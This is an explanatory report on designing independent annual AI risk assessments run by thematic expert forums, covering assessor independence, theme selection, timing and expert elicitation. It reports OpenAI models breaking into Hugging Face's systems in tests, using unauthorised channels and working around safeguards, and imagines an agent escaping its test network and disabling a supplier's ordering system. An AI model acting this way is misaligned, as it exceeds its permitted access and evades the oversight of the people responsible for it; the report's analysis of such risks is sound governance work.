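# Independent annual risk assessments of AI through thematic forums: design and independence

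## What an independent annual assessment of AI risk is

An independent annual assessment of AI risk is a yearly judgement, made by people AI companies do not control, of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause serious harm and how bad that harm would be. The companies are mostly frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose models. They test their own models and publish some of the results, which outsiders can rarely check in full. Demand for outside scrutiny grew in 2026 after AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools) repeatedly broke into other organisations' systems. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, say those breaches led to calls for better measurement and reporting. One way to organise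 the assessment is through thematic forums, which are standing groups of experts that each follow a single class of risk and contribute their findings to a joint report.

### Risk assessment, model evaluation and audit

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes the main goal of risk assessment as understanding how severe and how likely a potential harm is. Not all formal standards use "risk" in this sense. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that the general standard ISO 31000 treats risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including good effects, while the safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 treats it as the probability and severity of harm to people. A company using the general standard could reasonably list a delayed product launch among its risks. An outside assessor needs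 the safety definition, because most of the people who might be harmed do not work for the company.

Suppose a company trains a model that might help someone with no training in hacking break into a hospital's computer network. This worry has some basis, because the International AI Safety Report (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, notes that underground marketplaces now sell ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attacker needs.

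A *model evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Evaluators typically give a system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes. Here they might build a mock hospital network and ask two groups of novices to break in, one with the model and one without. Suppose 2 in 100 succeed without the model and 6 in 100 succeed with it. These figures are invented, but a real evaluation would produce figures of this kind.

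A *risk assessment* combines that result with facts that no test of the model can supply, such as how many novices would try, whether the version on sale refuses to help them, how quickly hospitals repair known weaknesses, and what happens to patients when the network goes down. If 500 novices a year attack hospitals, and the mock network is a fair copy of the real ones (a large assumption), the model raises the expected number of break-ins from 10 to 30. If the company's safeguards turn away nine in ten of those who ask for help, the 450 who are refused still succeed 9 times and the 50 who get help succeed 3 times. The total is then 12, so the same test result is compatible with either 20 extra break-ins a year or 2, depending on the safeguards.

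According to *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), an informative evaluation must take account of the whole path from model to harm, including who has access to the model and what other software it works with. The International AI Safety Report, as quoted in Computer Weekly, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of benchmark results alone to predict real-world risk.

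An *audit* checks a company's claims and practices against a stated standard or law. If the company has promised never to release a model with this ability unless a filter blocks requests for help with attacks, the auditor checks whether the filter exists and runs for every customer, and whether staff carried out the tests that the promise depends on. The company can pass the audit while the hospital is still in danger, because the promise may have been weak. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditing works only where there are meaningful standards to audit against and strong incentives to meet them.

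### Science, a company or an industry

Assessors can examine the state of scientific knowledge, one company or the whole industry, and each requires different evidence.

Scientists who assess the state of knowledge, as in the International AI Safety Report or on a United Nations panel, read published research and judge how far it supports a conclusion. They can judge how strong the evidence is that AI helps novice attackers in general, but they cannot tell from the literature whether a particular company's filter works.

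To learn that, someone has to look inside the company, as staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did at OpenAI in 2026. Researchers disagree about how much such a visit can establish. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including its computing hardware and decision-making, because a model can do damage even if the company only uses it internally. Kalkar and colleagues would tie each finding to a defined version of a system in a defined use, and would not treat it as a verdict on the developer. The difference matters for a yearly report because, as Brundage and colleagues themselves warn, an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change. They suggest periodic deep reviews for things that change more slowly, such as governance and safety culture. A yearly assessment of a company is therefore more reliable about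 how the company makes decisions than about how its latest model behaves.

An industry-wide assessment covers dangers that no single company's file would show. If one model refuses a novice's request, the novice can try a competitor's, so the hospital's exposure depends heavily on the weakest safeguards on the market. In July 2026, Partnership on AI, a non-profit with more than 150 partner organisations, announced an annual report of this type, "Global Responsible AI: Measures of Progress", which it describes as an independent assessment of the field. However, the report is based on a record in which organisations document their own actions, and some of Partnership on AI's partners help to fund the work.

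### Insiders, contractors and outsiders

People in the field classify assessors by how independent they are of the developer. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, distinguishes first-party evaluation by the developer, second-party evaluation by contractors, and third-party evaluation by independent outsiders. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says third-party evaluation matters because society needs forthright risk assessments from people with no commercial or contractual ties to developers.

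Sources differ on whether an evaluator paid by the developer counts as a third party. *FLARE-AI* classes an evaluator under contract to the developer as a second party, however independent its methods. Brundage and colleagues use "third party" for private auditors generally, and treat payment by the audited company as a danger to be reduced. A workable rule is that a third party is neither the developer nor one of its customers or business partners. In September 2026, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture for its first embedded evaluation partnership. Accenture is not a third party under this rule, because NPR reports that it already had a separate arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses.

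Brundage and colleagues give two reasons not to leave risk assessment to developers, even though developers know their models best. First, developers have a limited view of what their systems will do out in the world, and close-knit teams talk themselves out of doubts. Second, developers want to release their products. A safety team under deadline may feel pressure to narrow its tests or sign off early, and its managers are weighing the danger of a release against the revenue from it. Some evidence supports the first reason. Government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems before release, which developers then fixed. This shows that a second look is worth having, but does not quite show that it must come from outside. That part of the case rests on the argument about incentives.

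Lawmakers have so far mostly relied on developers to assess themselves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) catalogues 136 provisions. Of these, 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party, with some allowing either.

Outsiders start with less information, since most of them work from public documents and products, from which they can rarely tell whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. Assessors invited into a company learn more, but their access is still limited. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four research organisations would place assessors inside the company, two months after its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces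 new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors may ask to speak to staff beyond the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

They also have less money and equipment. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it uses their products without paying for all the computing power, and it has disclosed that this gives it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with them. Public bodies can depend on each other in the same way. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test of AI agents in 2025 for which Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into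 Kiswahili. The resulting report lists Kenyan staff as authors, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and no record shows Kenya running a model. Adan and colleagues conclude that taking part in an evaluation does not bring authority over it.

Above all, outside assessors can seldom insist on the terms they need. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to examine a model called Astra before its release. SecureBio reduced its plans to fit that schedule, but then received only four days. Under the voluntary standard that SecureBio follows, twenty days or more are often necessary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". An Illinois law will change this somewhat by requiring large frontier developers to undergo annual outside audits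 from 2028.

### The forum design

A thematic forum system would work roughly as follows. A small coordinating group, which no company or government controls, chooses the themes, such as cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control (when people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system). It appoints a standing group of experts to each theme and publishes their financial interests. During the year, each group collects research, evaluation results, incident reports and whatever evidence companies will let it see. The members then estimate how likely and how severe the harms in their theme are, giving their reasons and recording disagreements. Editors combine the chapters and check for overlaps, since two groups may count the same break-in by an AI agent, one as a cyberattack and the other as a loss of control. The joint report comes out on a fixed date, and the groups begin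 the following year by checking how accurate their earlier estimates were.

The independent annual assessment described here is a design. As of December 2026, no established institution works this way or uses this name, although several have some of the parts. A Carnegie Endowment (2024) paper proposed yearly assessments of advanced AI led mainly by independent scientists, on a faster schedule than a broader UN process could keep. The UN panel has since come closest in form, with a preliminary report across seven domains and a separate brief on loss of control. The Frontier Model Forum already divides its work by theme, with workstreams on biology, cyber, nuclear and security risks, but it is an industry body working with its member firms. Among regulators, the European Commission has appointed a scientific panel of 60 experts to advise on enforcing its AI Act, according to The Brussels Times'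 *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*, and the Dutch data protection authority publishes a report on AI risks twice a year.

### Four questions about independence

Adan and colleagues define independent evaluation as work in which evaluators can use their own judgement to choose methods and interpret results, and can report what they find, without undue influence from developers or from whoever supplies their computers and data. This definition is sound but hard to check from outside, so it is easier to answer four narrower questions.

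An assessor's independence depends partly on who funds it, whether through fees, donations or free computing. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, rules out any reward that depends on the findings. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, responds that the forum's written standard allows donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

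A company that can choose among several assessors can choose a lenient one. It can also shape the team after hiring it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI in many cases approves the individual members of the teams that assess it. The same problem arises when governments appoint experts. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, argue that a body appointed this way has to show that it is independent of states as well as industry.

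*Who controls access to evidence?* Assessors need access to documents, models and staff, and enough time to examine them. Control over next year's access matters too, because an assessor who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient this year.

It is hard to avoid giving the company some say over what the assessor publishes, since a full account of how a model helps someone attack a hospital would also help attackers. The terms of their agreement can still protect the assessor. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an agreement under which OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The agreement also lets Apollo explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

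An assessor can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. SecureBio was free to publish that OpenAI had given it four days, but that freedom did not get it more time. A forum that read only public papers could choose its own members and publish what it liked without any company's permission, but it would learn very little about the models that companies keep for internal use. To learn more, it would have to sign an access agreement, and the company would help write the terms.

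## Dividing the work into themes and setting the calendar

Before a forum can ask any company for access, its organisers have to decide which dangers get their own group and how often each group reports. A harm that no group covers will probably be missing from the joint report, and a finding about AI may be out of date before the next edition.

### Choosing the themes

Organisers can start from an existing list of risks. Researchers at MIT maintain the AI Risk Repository, which sorts the risks named in earlier frameworks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, has a much shorter list. Every company that signs its safety chapter must assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.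 Signatories must also look for other systemic risks.

| MIT domain | Subdomains | Closest systemic risk in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 3 | None |
| Privacy and security | 2 | None |
| Misinformation | 2 | Harmful manipulation, in part |
| Malicious actors | 3 | Weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation |
| Human-computer interaction | 2 | None |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 | None |
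| Failures and limits of AI systems | 6 | Loss of control |

Thirteen of the 24 subdomains belong to domains with no close match in the Code. They include unfair discrimination, leaks of personal data, worse jobs and environmental damage. A forum that copied the Code would have nobody working on them. However, the MIT list puts cyberattacks and weapons of mass harm in one subdomain, while the Code separates them. A forum with one group per subdomain would therefore have six groups for socioeconomic and environmental harm but only one for both cyberattacks and weapons of mass harm. That group would combine two unrelated professions, since an expert on computer networks is poorly placed to judge how hard it is to grow a virus.

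Having 24 groups would also be expensive. With 15 members each, they would need 360 experts, and there would be 276 pairs of groups whose findings might overlap. Four groups of the same size would need 60 experts and have six pairs to check.

Some incidents don't fit clearly into one group, however the organisers divide the work. Homeland Security News Wire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* recounts how OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026. The models had communicated through unauthorised channels and worked around their safeguards. Under the Code, this is both a cyberattack and a loss of control. The MIT taxonomy puts cyberattacks under malicious actors, but nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, so the incident fits better under failures of AI systems. Two groups could each leave such an incident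 to the other, or both could count it.

The same article describes the death by suicide of a 14-year-old boy who had heavily used a role-playing chatbot made by Character.AI. The case belongs in MIT's subdomain for overreliance and unsafe use. The Code's category of harmful manipulation mainly covers influence over large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, so a group assigned that category might never examine the case. The article, written by a legal scholar, proposes starting instead from the interests that AI can threaten, such as privacy, autonomy, equality and safety. The boy's case is easy to place in that scheme, but cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control would all fall under safety, and the forum would have to divide them again.

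The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group in Washington, warns more generally in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly built system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people, or do more to protect AI companies than the public. It gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' practices much. According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), CDT also notes that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights.

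Google's policy proposal of June 2026 calls for a new industry-funded regulatory body for the most advanced models, but would leave chatbots and automated decisions largely to existing law. Gondwe (2026) replies in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* that most existing laws focus on a specific harmful act, whereas much of the power of AI builds up gradually through dependency and repeated decisions.

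CDT's objection is correct about any forum that adopts only the Code's four themes, but it does not settle how much attention each harm deserves. Everyday harms are also hard to measure. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, points out that a count of incidents means little without the number of occasions on which one could have happened. For driverless cars, that number is miles driven. For hiring, nobody knows how many decisions AI shapes, even though an estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants. A group on discrimination would therefore spend much of its first year working out how often AI shapes such decisions, which is a reason to start the group early. A workable division has a few groups for the most severe dangers, at least one for harms that people already suffer, and a public list of incidents that no group has taken up.

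### Two proposals and what the UN adopted

In 2024 the main international assessment was a report led by the British government with a one-year mandate, and the UN was still negotiating its own panel. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argued that no single body could do the whole job. Governments are more likely to act on findings they helped write, but writing with governments is slow. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), 195 governments approve the summary line by line, and a full cycle typically takes five to seven years.

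They therefore wanted two processes. The UN would run a broad one over several years, in which governments and scientists covered the benefits and risks of AI. A separate body would report at least once a year on advanced AI only. Independent academics would control the text, and governments would do little more than endorse the list of questions. Keeping governments out of the drafting would let scientists publish forecasts and scenarios, which are easy to politicise. The UN could formally request the yearly report as an input to its own process, but the academics could publish without waiting for the UN.

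Pouget and colleagues found no ideal host. A network of government AI safety institutes had technical knowledge but few member countries. The OECD had long experience with yearly expert reports but a reputation as a club of rich nations. The International Science Council was independent but relied on project funding. They also noted that much of the best evidence belonged to companies, and suggested that trusted intermediaries could collect and anonymise it before publication.

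Eight months later, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, proposed thematic groups within the UN. An expert committee of 15 to 20 people would oversee four working groups of 15 to 20 each, on capabilities and risks, impacts, accessibility, and sustainable development. Each group would publish a report, an update six months later, and shorter reports on urgent topics. The committee could start drafting the annual report from the groups' first findings and revise it when the updates arrived.

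The themes suited the UN's members better than they would suit a risk assessment. One group would have covered malicious use, malfunction and loss of control, while two of the other three dealt mainly with access to AI and its uses. Morse and colleagues deliberately chose topics that would interest a wide range of states.

Nobody who worked for a company or government, or earned significant consulting income from one, could join the expert committee, although former employees could. But each working group could include up to three people with ties to industry or civil society, because the panel needed current information. Three members would be 15 to 20% of a group, which limits their votes more than their influence, since they may be the only members who have seen an unreleased model.

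Governments would have had a say through a council of 40 member states. Any member could add a dissenting footnote to the annual report, and a two-thirds majority (27 votes) could change the report's wording.

The UN adopted parts of both proposals. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and report every year, and no council of states can rewrite their text. The scientist-led report also continued as the International AI Safety Report, which now has interim updates between its yearly editions. Pouget and colleagues had wanted one expert report and one slower political process, but there are now two yearly expert reports. The UN panel still has to persuade governments to act on findings that governments did not negotiate.

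A panel also has to agree on what it is studying. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the UN's scientific panel defined AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that this drops the human-defined objectives in the OECD's 2019 definition. The objection applies to thematic forums too, because if every theme is something that AI systems do, no group has the job of examining the people who decided to build and release them.

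### When to assess

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of timing an assessment by assessors who work inside a company. A forum has the same options.

An *ad hoc* assessment happens when the developer and the assessor agree that it would be useful. It is easy to arrange and suits a first trial, because neither side has to commit to another. But developers may be more willing to invite assessors when they expect good results, and changes can go unchecked during long gaps between assessments.

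*Periodic* assessment, at fixed intervals, removes most of that discretion. Assessors can compare results over time and check whether a company fixed the weaknesses found last year. But the dates may fall at the wrong moment, and a company that knows them has time to tidy its documents and coach its staff.

In *event-triggered* assessment, a review starts when there is a large gain in capability, new permissions for AI agents, a failed safeguard or a serious incident. This focuses scarce experts on what has changed. But many of these triggers are visible only inside the company, so the company must report them promptly and honestly. Some triggers also occur only after the harm.

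Unannounced visits are routine in food hygiene and nuclear site inspections, and they make assessors more likely to see ordinary conditions. They are difficult at an AI company because assessors need vetting and secure computers before they can start, and the company might have to pause a large training run. Unannounced visits also add little where the evidence is hard to tidy up in advance.

*Continuous* assessment closes the gaps between visits. The United States has at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant, and its bank regulator keeps staff permanently at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Continuous assessment is the most demanding option for both assessors and companies, and assessors who spend years at a company may grow too friendly with its staff. Colleagues who work elsewhere can reduce that danger by reviewing the findings.

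Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter. If there are too few assessors, they would temporarily accept periodic reviews, with extra ones after important events. A forum can combine continuous assessment with periodic reviews more easily than an inspector can. Its members have to negotiate access only for company visits, so they can follow published research and incident reports all year, publish on fixed dates, and add a short note when something important happens.

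### How quickly a report ages

One reason to report more than once a year is that AI capabilities can keep growing after a report is published. If a measured capability doubles every *d* months, it will have grown by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) by the time a report is *t* months old.

Usable estimates of *d* exist for cyberattack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates the length of hacking task that a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with every eight months in the estimate made three months earlier. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the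 firm Lyptus Research, using a similar method with a 50% success rate, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

| Doubling time | Growth after 3 months | Growth after 6 months | Growth after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 1.6 times | 2.4 times | 5.9 times |
| 5.7 months (Lyptus Research) | 1.4 times | 2.1 times | 4.3 times |
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |

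Suppose an annual report finds that the best model can reliably complete one-hour tasks. If that length doubles every 4.7 months, it will be almost six hours by the time the next report is due. A quarterly report would be much less out of date, because the length would have risen to only about an hour and a half before the next one.

A report starts to age when its authors stop collecting evidence. If editing takes three months, a yearly report is 15 months old when its successor appears, and the capability has grown about ninefold in that time. A quarterly report with the same editing time is six months old when it is replaced, and the capability has grown by a factor of 2.4. Faster editing therefore helps a quarterly report nearly as much as more frequent publication.

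These factors describe performance on a test, and the danger to a hospital may not grow at the same rate. Real growth also comes in jumps, when companies release new models. The trend may also underestimate growth, because two models released after February, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded it. AISI could not determine by how much, because the models succeeded at nearly all of its longest tasks, and only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more.

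Harder tests do not last long either. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, describes a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models took control of it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the network took five months to build and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. A median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network, so the result does not show that AI can break into any well-defended organisation.

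Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) reports that the cyber agencies of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had already warned in June that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated within months.

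The lag between the best closed models and models anyone can download matters as much as the doubling time. In July 2026 AISI found that this lag was four to seven months for cyber ability. If a yearly report came out just before a dangerous new closed model, attackers could download something similar before the next edition. A quarterly report would appear at least once during a lag of four months or more, while defenders still had time to prepare.

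Not every theme needs this pace. A group on employment might have little new data each quarter and spend its time rewriting old findings. It makes more sense for each forum to set its own interval, with all of them contributing to the same annual report.

### One year in an imagined cyber forum

A hypothetical cyber forum begins its second year in January 2027. Its 16 members include network engineers, a hospital security manager, an insurer and several researchers who test models. They first publish their financial interests and then score the forum's estimates from the year before. They had given a 30% chance that a model would break into a hardened network unaided during 2026. Two models did, so the members write down why they thought it unlikely. They then choose questions that somebody can settle at the end of the year. One is whether a downloadable model will solve AISI's Zero Energy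 network by December 31. Another is how many hospitals will lose their main computer systems for more than a day to attackers who use AI.

In February and March they collect test results, incident reports and whatever companies will share. Hospitals in one country report 80 successful break-ins over the past year, up from 40. The security manager asks how many attempts there were and learns that recorded attempts rose from 10,000 to 30,000. The success rate has fallen from 4 per thousand to about 2.7, so the defences are stopping a larger share of attempts even though break-ins have doubled. The April report gives both the number of break-ins and the success rate. Each member also writes down estimates privately before the group discusses them, and the report includes the range.

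In May a downloadable model solves Zero Energy. The members had agreed in January that this would trigger a special note, so five of them publish a four-page note within ten days. They raise the forum's estimate for hospital shutdowns and name the kinds of equipment that hospitals should take off the internet first. The July report replaces the note with a fuller analysis.

In August, an AI agent that a software company is testing escapes from its test network and disables a hospital supplier's ordering system. Two forums want to take the case. The coordinating group enters the incident once in the forums' shared register. The cyber forum takes the lead and estimates the damage from similar break-ins. The loss-of-control forum examines why the agent ignored its limits and how likely other agents are to do the same.

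The cyber forum stops collecting evidence for the annual report on September 30, and in October the forums exchange draft chapters. The editors find that the cyber forum expects downloadable models to catch up with closed ones in five months, while the biology forum assumes a year. The biology forum has used an old figure, so it corrects its estimates, though the time to catch up may still differ between the two fields.

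Next the editors combine the probabilities. All the forums define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 100 people or costs at least $10 billion. For 2028, the cyber forum puts the chance of a catastrophe in its field at 10%, and the loss-of-control forum puts the chance in its field at 5%. The two forums agree that both estimates include a 3% chance of the same scenario, an escaped agent that attacks a network. The editors count that scenario once, so the chance of a catastrophe in either field is 12%. Two members of the cyber forum think even this is far too high, and the report prints their reasons beside the estimate.

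The joint report comes out on November 30, two months after the cutoff for evidence. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of tasks models can complete grows by about a third in that period, so the cyber chapter opens with a page on what has changed since September.

In December the coordinating group reviews the incidents that no forum took on. In one, a hospital's AI scheduling system had for most of the year given later appointments to patients who spoke little English. Neither the cyber forum nor the loss-of-control forum had taken it on, because nobody had broken into the system and it had worked as its designers intended. The group decides to set up a forum on discrimination in January.

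## Turning expert judgement into estimates of risk

The imagined cyber forum put the chance of a catastrophe in its field at 10%. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of past accidents, but a forum on AI has few disasters to count, and many of the systems that worry its members did not exist two years earlier. Model evaluations supply only part of the missing evidence, so the forum also has to use *expert elicitation*, a structured way of asking experts for their judgement. The result depends a good deal on whom the forum asks, how it words the question and how it combines the replies.

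### How a Delphi study works

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions separately, read each other's answers and reasons without names attached, and can then revise their own answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mentions a review of 13 Delphi studies on the future of AI between 2014 and 2024. In a later Delphi study on risk, run by a team led from MIT, 272 experts rated the 24 risks in MIT's taxonomy (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

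The organisers begin by deciding who counts as an expert. The MIT team required two years' work in a relevant role or three substantive contributions on AI governance and risk. They invited 826 people directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form or joined through professional networks. The panel covered 37 countries, but 79% of the experts whose region the team recorded were in Europe or North America. Nine worked for frontier AI companies. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, though the team says the bank had no influence on the data or the analysis.

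Each expert then chose which risks to rate. Only 34 felt qualified to judge environmental harm, while 163 rated the lack of transparency in AI systems. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and could explain their reasons in writing. One expert rating unfair discrimination put 70 points on "substantial" harm and 30 on "severe", reasoning that biased systems for hiring, credit and healthcare were spreading quickly without adequate safeguards.

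The first round took place in September 2025. In October the experts received charts of everyone's answers and the written comments, and could revise their ratings. Some replied to one another. One was surprised that so few colleagues thought arts and recreation were at high risk from toxic content. Another decided "after further reflection" to rate governments and regulators as highly responsible for AI that works worse for some groups of people. A third round in November repeated the process.

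Feedback of this kind should remove disagreements caused by misreading a question while preserving real ones. It also takes time. The paper came out seven months after the last round, long enough for an estimate about cyberattacks to go out of date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes Real-Time AI Delphi, a version that uses generative AI to support the process and might shorten it.

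People also drop out. At MIT, 214 of the 272 experts (79%) finished all three rounds. This can skew the results if those who leave think differently from those who stay. Suppose a panel starts with an average estimate of 15%, and the 21% who leave averaged 5%. The average among the rest is then almost 18%, although nobody has changed their mind. A forum can guard against this by publishing the first-round answers of the people who left.

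The last step is to combine the answers. The MIT team took the plain average of everyone's severity ratings for each risk.

### What the MIT panel concluded

The experts rated each risk over the five years to 2030 under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations carry on as they are and add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The team kept the second description short to avoid anchoring people on a particular budget, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

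A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparably large damage to things such as democracy or privacy. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, experts were to use the highest level that applied if a risk could cause several types of harm, so a risk could count as catastrophic without killing anyone.

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. These are the five risks with the highest average severity:

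| Risk | Experts claiming expertise | Business as usual | 95% interval | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

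"Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from abilities such as deception and weapons design, whether it comes from misuse, an accident or the AI system itself. This category overlaps with "weapons and cyberattacks", so adding their percentages would count some scenarios twice. With pragmatic mitigations, only five risks stayed above 10%, including environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%), but none fell below 5%.

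The intervals in the table are for the panel's average, but individual experts were much further apart. Saeri and colleagues found that typical severity scores clustered around "substantial", while experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe was. They disagreed more about risks with little historical precedent, such as AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with people's. They agreed more about who would suffer. The team counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median on a five-point scale and a majority chose the median itself. By that test, experts agreed on 81% of the ratings of "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of those of "moderately vulnerable".

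The chance of at least one catastrophe cannot be calculated from the separate estimates for the 18 risks alone, because it also depends on how correlated the risks are. If each had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. If either all of them happened or none did, it would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined chance, and they warn that the risks are probably correlated.

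MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's own summary, argues that most risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and require mitigation. But the paper calls 10% a descriptive reference level and acknowledges that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks across it. The ranking of the risks is therefore better evidence than the number of risks above 10%.

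### A survey with a second kind of expert

The MIT panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, few of whom had shown that they could forecast accurately. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, questions superforecasters as well as experts. Superforecasters are people who have done unusually well in past forecasting tournaments. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) questions the same people repeatedly over three years to see who changes their mind and when. *Wave 2* (2025) describes an earlier round with 277 experts (including computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and think-tank staff), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

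The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports results from the ninth round, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. For one question, participants estimated the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Experts and superforecasters both thought that if such an event happens, there is an even chance it will come by 2035.

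Another question concerned a far larger disaster, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a slow-progress scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the estimates that assume neither scenario.

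| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No scenario given | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Superforecasters gave a higher number than experts on the smaller event, but they have given much lower ones on human extinction. 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* discusses the institute's 2022 tournament, in which experts put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6% and superforecasters put it at 1%. A forum that recruits only experts will therefore tend to report higher estimates for the worst outcomes. If it recruits both groups, its average will depend on how many of each it invites.

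One study puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 21% and the other at 0.3%. Most of that gap comes from how they define a catastrophe. The lower estimate is for the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. MIT's threshold is about 1 million deaths, and MIT also counts financial and political harm.

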